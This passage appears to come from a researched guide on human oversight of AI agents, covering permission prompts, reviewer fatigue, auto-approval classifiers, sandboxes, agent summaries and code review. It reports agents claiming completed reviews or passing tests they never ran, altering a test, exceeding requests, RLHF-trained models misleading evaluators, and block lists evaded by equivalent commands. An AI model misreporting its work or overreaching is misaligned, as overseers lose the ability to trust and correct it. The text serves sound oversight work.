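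The model minimises time, so deleting a customer database counts the same as putting the wrong stapler in a shopping basket if both steps take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions as future work.

The model also assumes that users always notice a wrong result when they check it, and that once they confirm a step, all earlier steps are correct. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake. In the other three, people saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but missed the first bad step. A missed error is worse than an unnecessary check because nobody goes back to look for the error.

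### When the reviewer gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets less reliable with every request. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A *guard*, a program that combines fixed rules with a language model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer.

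The chance that the reviewer judges request number ℓ properly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* requests, she makes no mistakes. After that her reliability falls by 0.02 per request until it reaches 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she reads the 45th request with reliability 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, and from the 65th onwards she stops only one dangerous action in five.

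Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never sends them to her or because she is too tired to stop them. Lowering the threshold reduces the first problem and increases the second. Turan found the threshold that let the fewest through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
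|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, showing the reviewer 80 actions instead of all 125 cut the danger that got through from 57% to 42%. Showing her less helps only when the withheld requests are safer than the others. If the guard had withheld requests at random, she would have caught fewer dangerous actions, since in this model even an exhausted reviewer catches some of those she sees. Turan's guard was poor at telling safe from dangerous actions on this difficult set, but it was evidently good enough to produce a gain.

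The result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured on people. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never takes a break. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, which is below the floor Turan set for an exhausted reviewer. The labels are also weak evidence. One person labeled all 125 actions and marked 83 as needing human review or a block, a far larger share than in ordinary work. Turan also had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45.

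So the 64% is not a setting to copy. The simulation does show that an extra prompt can hurt, which is a reason to be selective about which prompts to show.

### When a prompt is worth showing

Zhou's model leaves out damage and Turan's leaves out time, but a rough rule can combine them. Let *p* be the chance that an action is faulty, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *H* the time needed to repair the damage, and *t* the time needed to read the prompt. Showing the prompt saves time on average if

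p × c × H > t.

Suppose one database command in 500 is wrong and a wrong one takes ten hours to repair. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, a prompt saves an average of 36,000 × 0.136 / 500, or about 10 seconds, which is roughly how long it takes to read. At a catch rate of 50%, it saves 36 seconds. If the agent is instead editing a file that the developer can restore in a minute, a prompt saves about a sixtieth of a second at the testers' catch rate, and it isn't worth showing however carefully she reads. The rule still overstates the value of prompts, because it ignores how each one tires the reader for the next.

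The alternatives to frequent prompts change different parts of this inequality. Some reduce the number of prompts, in the hope that people will read the remaining ones better. Others make the damage easier to notice or repair.

### Asking less often

Approving a plan once takes the least effort from the user, but it has the weaknesses that the experiments on plans found, and it can't cover what the agent decides later. The theatre plan, for example, includes adding an expiry time to each reservation but doesn't give the address of the database the agent will change.

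Users can also set rules in advance, for example that the agent may never delete anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 were overreach, where the assistant went beyond the request, for instance by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

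One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant for approval. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
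| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model screened the actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participants' own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants who set rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they blocked less overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were later asked about. Part of this high approval rate is a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. Selection can't explain all of it, because nearly everyone (31 of 35) chose "ask" for sending and publishing. Of those 31, 48% approved a public post about the user's travels, compared with 21% of the people asked to approve every action.

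Perhaps people who had set a rule felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. And some overreach was mild enough to welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Even so, the group with the fewest overreach prompts per person approved the largest share of them, which suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better answers.

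A model can also do most of the approving. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, a classifier labels each risky command safe or dangerous. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

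The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, who had blocked only 13.6% themselves. It did worse on 52 real cases from Anthropic employees' sessions in which an agent had gone too far, letting 17% through. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. Asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

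Anthropic says this version of the classifier may be a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That caution seems right. The comparison favours the classifier because the testers did so badly, and it covers only 52 cases. But approval is a weak safeguard when the person has stopped reading what they approve.

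### Making mistakes cheap

Confining the agent to a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and services its commands can reach, can make many permission prompts unnecessary. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of developers were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

Sandboxes are hard to configure correctly, though. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox was too strict or too permissive for the work. A sandbox that is too strict blocks test suites and builds, and several tools then offer to rerun the failed command outside it. After enough of these offers, people turn the sandbox off. A sandbox that is too permissive lets the agent delete the project's own files or leak a password it can read.

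Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still, because different commands can have the same effect. A tool that blocks the usual delete command may allow a short Python program that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports of filters that checked a command's text but missed its effect. They recommend rules about files instead, so that a protected file stays protected whatever command the agent tries.

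Another way to cut prompts is to sort actions by whether they can be undone. This matters because, in the damage reports, 40% of the losses whose outcome was known were permanent and only 31% were easy to reverse. Auto mode already does some of this sorting. It lets the agent edit files in the project folder without any check, because *version control*, which stores earlier versions of files, lets the user see and reverse the edits.

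YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, holds back every change an agent makes to files until the user accepts it. The agent can see what each command changed and undo its own mistakes. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the task, and it stayed among the held changes for the user to find.

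YoloFS therefore replaces many small approvals with one large one, and a user who skims the final list will accept those three. Some actions, such as reading a password or sending an email, also can't wait for a final review because nobody can undo them, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens a sensitive file. Prompts are worth the user's time in these cases, and there should be few enough of them to read properly.

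### Showing the effect instead of the command

The remaining prompts can be made easier to judge. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoice rows into that file. If the prompt shows only the current action, the user can't tell that the file contains those rows.

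The researchers recruited 80 volunteers, divided them among four versions of the prompt, and had each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
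| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

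Participants probably also read more suspiciously than people at work would, because half the requests were unsafe. The extra care took time. At the participants' speeds, the theatre developer would need about 13 minutes for 24 full prompts and less than 7 for 24 short ones, so full prompts suit a tool that rarely asks.

The statement of the effect must also come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues generate it from a separate record of what the agent did, because an agent that has misunderstood the task would also describe the effect wrongly. In a test without human participants, their monitoring program detected 89.2% of the violations, and a reader would have seen a reassuring prompt for the rest.

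### Watching the run live

Instead of answering scheduled prompts, a user can also watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by adding an item to the basket or ticking a consent box in advance. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings of it. They could pause or skip the recordings, and letting a recording play on counted as approval.

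According to the paper's text, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised. Its detailed results show an improvement in only 10. In four others, everybody avoided the manipulation under both conditions, and in the remaining two the supervisors did worse. The largest gain was on the pre-ticked consent box, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided when supervising. With about 11 people per task and condition, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

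The supervisors often succeeded without noticing the trick. They stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Participants were slightly less aware of manipulation when they supervised (66% reported noticing none, against 59% when they worked alone), because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones". Supervisors who watch only the agent's path would also miss the theatre's late payer, because that fault lies in something the agent never did.

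Stopping at the first surprise is sensible, and it works best where surprises are visible. But live supervision takes as long as the run itself, which rules it out for a developer running several agents at once or one agent overnight. Live supervision makes most sense for a short, unfamiliar task on a site that handles payments.

### Sorting the theatre's 24 prompts

Most of the 24 prompts in the theatre job are unnecessary. The agent can read the code and edit files in the project without approval, because the developer will see the edits in the diff and can reverse them with version control. It can also run the tests without approval in a sandbox. It needs to ask only before running a command that reaches outside the project, such as the nineteenth prompt's command, which adds the expiry time to the database.

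If she keeps that prompt, it should begin with the effect: "This changes the live database that customers are using." She is much more likely to notice this than an address in the middle of a command. Giving the sandbox only the password for the test copy is safer still, because the command for the live database would then fail even if she approved it.

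## Judging a finished task from its summary and step log

When the theatre agent finishes, the developer has its two-sentence summary and the 140-entry log that records the altered test. She could approve the job after reading only the summary, or she could read the whole log. Most people do something in between, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on spot checks and rules of thumb. How well that works depends on what agents put in their summaries and what makes readers believe them.

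### What agents' summaries leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final summaries with the logs of thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of what the agent had done. Some omission is inevitable in a short summary. But while summaries matched the actions of agents that kept to their plans, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison covers only broad types of action, such as reading and writing files, so it doesn't show that the summaries were false. Still, a developer who approved the plan will probably find the summary familiar and reassuring, whether or not the agent did what she approved.

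Some of the agents' claims were false. One agent wrote "All tests pass" without running a test, after twelve actions that only read files and searched the test code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such claims with a language model, but its judgments agreed poorly with their own reading of the logs and were too lenient on the agents, so they draw no conclusion from the count.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of false claim more reliably. They asked agents running on twelve recent models to review every file in a folder, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The files were short enough for each model to take in all at once. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this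 lenient standard, agents read every file in 366 of 1,140 runs. In the other 774 runs, they admitted the gap 152 times, didn't mention it 213 times, and claimed a complete review 409 times. Even if all 366 complete runs had ended with the same claim, more than half of the claims of a complete review would have been false. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

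A summary can also describe each step correctly and still be wrong about the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000. The agent then told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious findings. But the search page still requested 100 results each time, so the change had no effect. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

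Agents are more believable when they report failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents. Nine of the builders' final accounts conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 accounts that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little to gain by inventing a failure.

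### Length and confident wording

A false claim would do less harm if readers could tell it from a true one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people, who read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most participants didn't know enough to judge the exam questions themselves. When they chose their own answers after seeing GPT-3.5's, they were right 51% of the time, while the model was right 52% of the time.

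When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the exam answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that a participant trusted the right one more was 59% to 60%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

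In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The longer the explanation, the more people trusted it. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version, which is no real difference. A longer summary from an agent may therefore win approval without giving the reviewer better grounds for it.

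Wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was highest when the model wrote that it was sure, lower when it was "somewhat sure", and lowest when it was "not sure". This response is reasonable, and it would help people if the wording were accurate. To see how much, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, because they still didn't know the subject. A reviewer is in a better position because she can investigate the results that an honest agent tells her to doubt.

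Hedging doesn't help if it is unrelated to accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but no more accurate. In other words, they became warier of right and wrong answers alike. Hedging can even increase trust, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes, citing an experiment in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty did so.

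Hedges may also disappear before they reach the reviewer. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed texts to each other about a hundred times. Hedged language became more assertive, and readers found the final versions more credible than the originals. An agent's work is passed on far fewer times, but the main agent often summarises what its subagents (helpers that do parts of the task) have written. If a subagent writes "I couldn't confirm this price", the final summary might give the price without that warning.

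### Readable text and visible evidence

Psychologists have long found that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. This matters for AI summaries because AI text is generally easy to read. When participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts, they found the human-written one more readable only about 30% of the time. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) varied whether people edited a scientific abstract written by an AI or by a person. Those who started from AI text were more confident in the result, mostly because they found it more readable. But when nobody knew who had written the originals, reviewers accepted the edited abstracts from both groups about equally often.

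The evidence that fluent writing makes false claims harder to spot is weaker. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people rated fluent but false AI text at 6.28 on average and true text at 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. They evidently couldn't tell the two apart, but the result can't show that fluency was the reason.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared participants who saw only a model's answer with others who also saw an explanation. The explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67% to 78% when the model was right, but lowered their accuracy to 17% when the model was wrong. Whether explanations help overall therefore depends on how often the model is right, and a reviewer can't know whether it is right about the result in front of her.

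Showing sources can also make people more confident in wrong judgments. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who checked claims with a model's explanation, with retrieved source passages, or with both. Those who saw source passages were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, whether their judgments were right or wrong. Sources can help people find errors, but people have to open them and check whether they support the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the claims only weak support.

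### When training rewards approval

Developers train language models partly on human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people approve answers because they sound right, training could teach a model to sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories, using two kinds of simulated human judgment, and to write short programs. People then judged the output from before and after training. The 35 people who evaluated the story answers had three minutes for each, while the 10 students who evaluated the programs had ten minutes and could run tests.

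| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong output approved, before | Wrong output approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments specific to the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics for its wrong answers. The trained programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes, so fatigue doesn't explain the result.

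Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found serious faults in the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers wasn't given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. They repeated the general-preferences version with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two versions in full, and they still think that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

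Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less to reviewers, because the software faults affected how the models learned, not how people responded to them. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers when the supporting arguments were better. Reviewers also have reason to expect misleading summaries whatever the effect of training, because Smyth and colleagues found them in commercial agents doing ordinary reviews.

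### The price that the agent guessed

Agent work differs from question answering because a reviewer can look at what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

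In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and watched or reviewed them as they liked. The interface showed a plan, a description of every action, short summaries, screenshots and a final answer. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed, none of whom got the right answer.

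The guess is easy to miss, as an example with invented prices shows. Say the agent finds that an adult ticket costs $40 and that the two-year-old gets in free. It can't find the price for the five-year-old and assumes $30. Four visits then cost 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) = $440, so if the passes cost $280, the family saves $160. But if the five-year-old's ticket really costs $22, the family saves only $128. Someone who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake, the steps are in a sensible order, and most of the prices come from a web page. Participants in the third study often checked the calculations, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

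The task had other hidden choices. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one only weekend prices. Washington State residents also pay a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

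The log can also be wrong. In a food-ordering task, it recorded that the agent had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket in the browser held only two, which even a careful reading of the log would not have revealed.

### Three shorter versions of the log

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study. Each linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full log stayed available beside it:

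- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A cited text explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the evidence.
- A checklist showed which requirements of the request the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

The 12 participants judged finished tasks, two wrong and one right with each display:

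| Display | Wrong results caught | Right results approved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The flowchart results suggest why a sensible-looking process is dangerous. People who approved a wrong result often explained that the agent's steps were reasonable, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart makes it easy to compare the agent's process with one's own, because it shows that the agent visited the staff directory or looked up the prices, but not whether it read them correctly. People responded to plausible plans in much the same way before the agent started work.

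The checklist organises the evidence by requirement instead, so a reader can check whether the agent met each one. Listing the assumptions also reveals choices that a flowchart hides. For the aquarium, the list would include "the youth price is an estimate", whereas a flowchart might show only a box for calculating the total.

The samples are too small to settle which display is best. Treating each judgment as independent gives a plausible range for the catch rate of about 22% to 59% with the flowchart and 45% to 81% with the checklist. The true ranges are wider, because each person judged two wrong results per display. Each display also had its own tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier. People spent longer with the checklist and opened the full log eight times while using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Some of the checklist's advantage may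 come from making people look further.

### A better display with the same catch rate

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of each set were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The averages in the paper imply how those judgments divide up:

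| | Ordinary display | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results approved | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when approving a right result (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The improved display didn't raise the share of errors people caught, though they caught them about 40 seconds faster. The gain in accuracy came from two people who had wrongly rejected sound results with the ordinary display. With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less confident when they approved a wrong result than when they approved a right one. That difference vanished with the improved display, so a reviewer could no longer use how sure she felt to decide which approvals to recheck.

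The intervals are wide here too. The display's effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. Confidence in wrongly approved results rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes no effect.

A separate experiment in *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) supports this pattern. It tested a display that picks out the web pages an agent's answer depends on and reopens them as the agent left them, with filters and searches in place. Fourteen people used it for four tasks and an ordinary display for four others. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the new display and 17 of 28 with the ordinary one. The difference in overall accuracy (82% against 75%) wasn't significant.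 With the new display, participants finished faster and their average confidence was higher (6.1 out of 7, against 4.8). Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

### Logs too long, summaries too short

Zhang and colleagues also found that across 96 web tasks, agents took 12.3 steps on average, but a reader needed only 3.1 of them to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and other overhead, which make the full log a lot to read even for a short task. In a 140-entry log like the theatre's, the reader may give up before she reaches the entry that matters.

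Someone or something has to choose what stays in a shorter version of the log. If the agent chooses, its summary will leave out whatever it overlooked. A separate model can choose instead, as in *HANSEL*, where GPT-5.4 found 86% of the pages that people had marked as relevant, but the 14% it missed may include the page with the fault. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their checklists by hand, which nobody would do for every task. Even then, the ticks were based on the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick.

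Better displays are worth having because they save time and show people where to look. But catch rates stayed between a half and two-thirds in both experiments that compared a new display with an ordinary one, even though participants knew they were being tested. People with other work to do would probably catch less. To do much better, a reviewer needs information that the agent didn't select.

### Checking the result from outside

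The most useful place to start is the outcome. Before reading the summary, you can reread the request, write down what should now be true, and check whether it is. For the food order, that means opening the basket and counting the items. For a code change, it means finding the change where it was supposed to go. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a case in which an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported that it was done, but the work was on a different branch (a separate line of changes) from the one requested. Looking at the requested branch would have revealed this faster than reading the log.

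Next, it helps to look for what the agent did not find or do. If the checklist had a real advantage in the second study, it came partly from showing these gaps. One participant ranked it first because only the checklist showed what the agent had been unable to find. You can ask the agent to list every value it estimated, every source it couldn't open and every part of the request it skipped. Any gap it admits is probably real, but a report of no gaps proves little. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, most of those with gaps didn't admit them.

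A program can check for some omissions without relying on what the agent says. It can compare the files in the request with the files that the log shows the agent opening. If the agent says that all tests pass, the program can look for a command that ran the tests and for any changes to the tests. In the theatre job, a list of the existing tests that the agent edited would have one item, so the developer could find the altered test without reading the other 139 log entries.

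Finally, you can check one important fact against a source the agent didn't supply. The aquarium answer depends on four prices (adult, five-year-old, two-year-old and annual pass), so checking one at random would find the guess only a quarter of the time. It makes more sense to check the price with the weakest source, which here is the one with no web page behind it. The aquarium's website or a phone call would settle it. No experiment has measured how much a single outside check helps. But in the *HANSEL* study, people who reached the right answer with the ordinary display often did so by comparing the agent's answer with web pages they had opened themselves, and took less than three minutes on average.

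The theatre developer most needs to check that customers who pay keep their seats. She can test this on a copy of the site by shortening the time limit to one minute, reserving a seat, starting to pay and delaying the bank's confirmation until the clean-up job has run. If the seat is back on sale when the payment arrives, she has found the fault, regardless of the summary and the green tick.

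## Reviewing a long code change

The theatre developer can find the late-payment fault by using the site, because ordinary customers sometimes have slow banks. Other faults appear only when someone does something an ordinary customer never would, and she usually has to read the diff to find those.

A reviewer has to check that the changed lines are correct and work out what the change should do and why it does it this way. She has to trace its effects on code that the diff doesn't show, since a function that works by itself can still break whatever calls it. She also has to notice what is missing, which the diff doesn't mark. The *Replication Package for Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes understanding the change as the main challenge for ten experienced reviewers whom researchers observed across 25 reviews.

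### A cancel button for everybody's bookings

Suppose the developer's next request is "Let customers cancel their bookings online". The agent's diff contains this invented function:

```diff
+ @app.post("/bookings/<int:booking_id>/cancel")
+ @login_required
+ def cancel_booking(booking_id):
+     """Cancel a booking and put its seats back on sale."""
+     booking = Booking.get_or_404(booking_id)
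+     if booking.show.has_started():
+         return error("This show has already started.")
+     booking.release_seats()
+     booking.status = "cancelled"
+     db.commit()
+     email_cancellation(booking.customer)
+     return redirect("/account")
```

The first two lines create a web address that includes the booking's number and turn away anyone who hasn't logged in. The rest finds the booking, refuses to cancel if the show has started, puts the seats back on sale, saves the cancellation, emails the customer and returns to the account page. The agent also wrote three tests, all of which pass. In one, a customer cancels her booking, and in the others, the site refuses a visitor who hasn't logged in and a customer whose show has started.

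The function never checks whose booking it is. Any logged-in customer who sends the request with a different number can cancel a stranger's seats. The developer's request ruled this out with the word "their", and two more lines of code would enforce it. Whether she notices depends on how she reads:

| Reading habit | Finds the fault? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each line for mistakes | No | Every line does its job |
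| Checking that the tests pass | No | In every test the customer cancels her own booking |
| Clicking the new button | No | The account page lists only the customer's own bookings |
| Reading the tests as a list of situations | Perhaps | She has to think of the situation that isn't there |
| Comparing the code with the request, word by word | Probably | Nothing in the code corresponds to "their" |
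| Opening the existing function that displays a booking | Probably | That function compares the booking's customer with the logged-in user |
| Asking who else could send this request | Yes | Any customer could |

The habits that work all bring in something from outside the diff, such as the request, older code or an imagined stranger. The only hint in the diff itself is that the email goes to `booking.customer`, which might make a suspicious reader wonder whether the customer is always the person who pressed the button.

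### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers often miss faults like this, and they find many more when told what kind of fault to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them professional developers, review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. Everyone was told to assume the code compiled and passed its tests. The change had two security faults. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

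| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems (41) | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change (41) | 46% | 68% |

One extra instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist added a significant improvement. Only one of the 33 people with no special instructions found the password in the log, and that person worked at a bank that warned its staff about logging sensitive data. Others said they had been thinking about structure and readability, and one assumed somebody else would assess security separately.

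Both faults were visible in the diff, whereas the cancel function's fault is an omission. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) is a closer match. It reports an experiment with 146 people on code that failed to check what users typed in. Braz and colleagues found that many missed the fault at first, and that a significant number of those found it once they heard that the code contained a vulnerability. A reviewer at work wouldn't know that in advance. Even the milder instruction to look for security problems directs her attention, and Braz and colleagues concentrate on faults found, so the gain may have come with more false alarms.

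### Reasons that nobody can supply

When a colleague writes the cancel function, the reviewer can ask why it doesn't compare the customer with the logged-in user, and the colleague may say they forgot. If an agent wrote it, she can ask the agent, but she has to check its generated answer too. The person who gave the agent the task may never have thought about this comparison.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the 225 who answered a question about what makes such pull requests harder to approve, 158 described them as harder. The most common reason, given by 64 people, was that the code didn't take account of the rest of the project or its unwritten rules. Another 47 mentioned unclear intent, and 47 mentioned the lack of an author who could answer for the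 code. One wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to". When the logic is complicated, 71% said they ask a human author to clarify it, but only 50% said they ask the person who prompted an AI.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) uses the term *intent debt* for the lack of written goals that people and agents need when they change a system later. It describes tools that predict the intent behind an AI-written diff, score how far the code has drifted from it and point reviewers to risky regions. Such tools could save a reviewer time, but a prediction based on the code alone would miss whatever the code misses. A tool that read the cancel function would infer that the developer wanted a way to cancel a booking, which is what the function provides. The word "their" in the original request would be lost unless somebody kept the request with the change.

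Reviewers can also mistake ease of reading for understanding. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* describes reviewers judging that they probably understand a change because it feels easy. It argues that junior programmers are at greater risk, because recognising a gap in your knowledge takes some of the same skill as filling it. A quick test is to explain aloud what the change does for each kind of user. A reviewer can easily explain what the cancel function does for the customer who owns the booking, but not what it does for a different customer.

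### How much code a person can review

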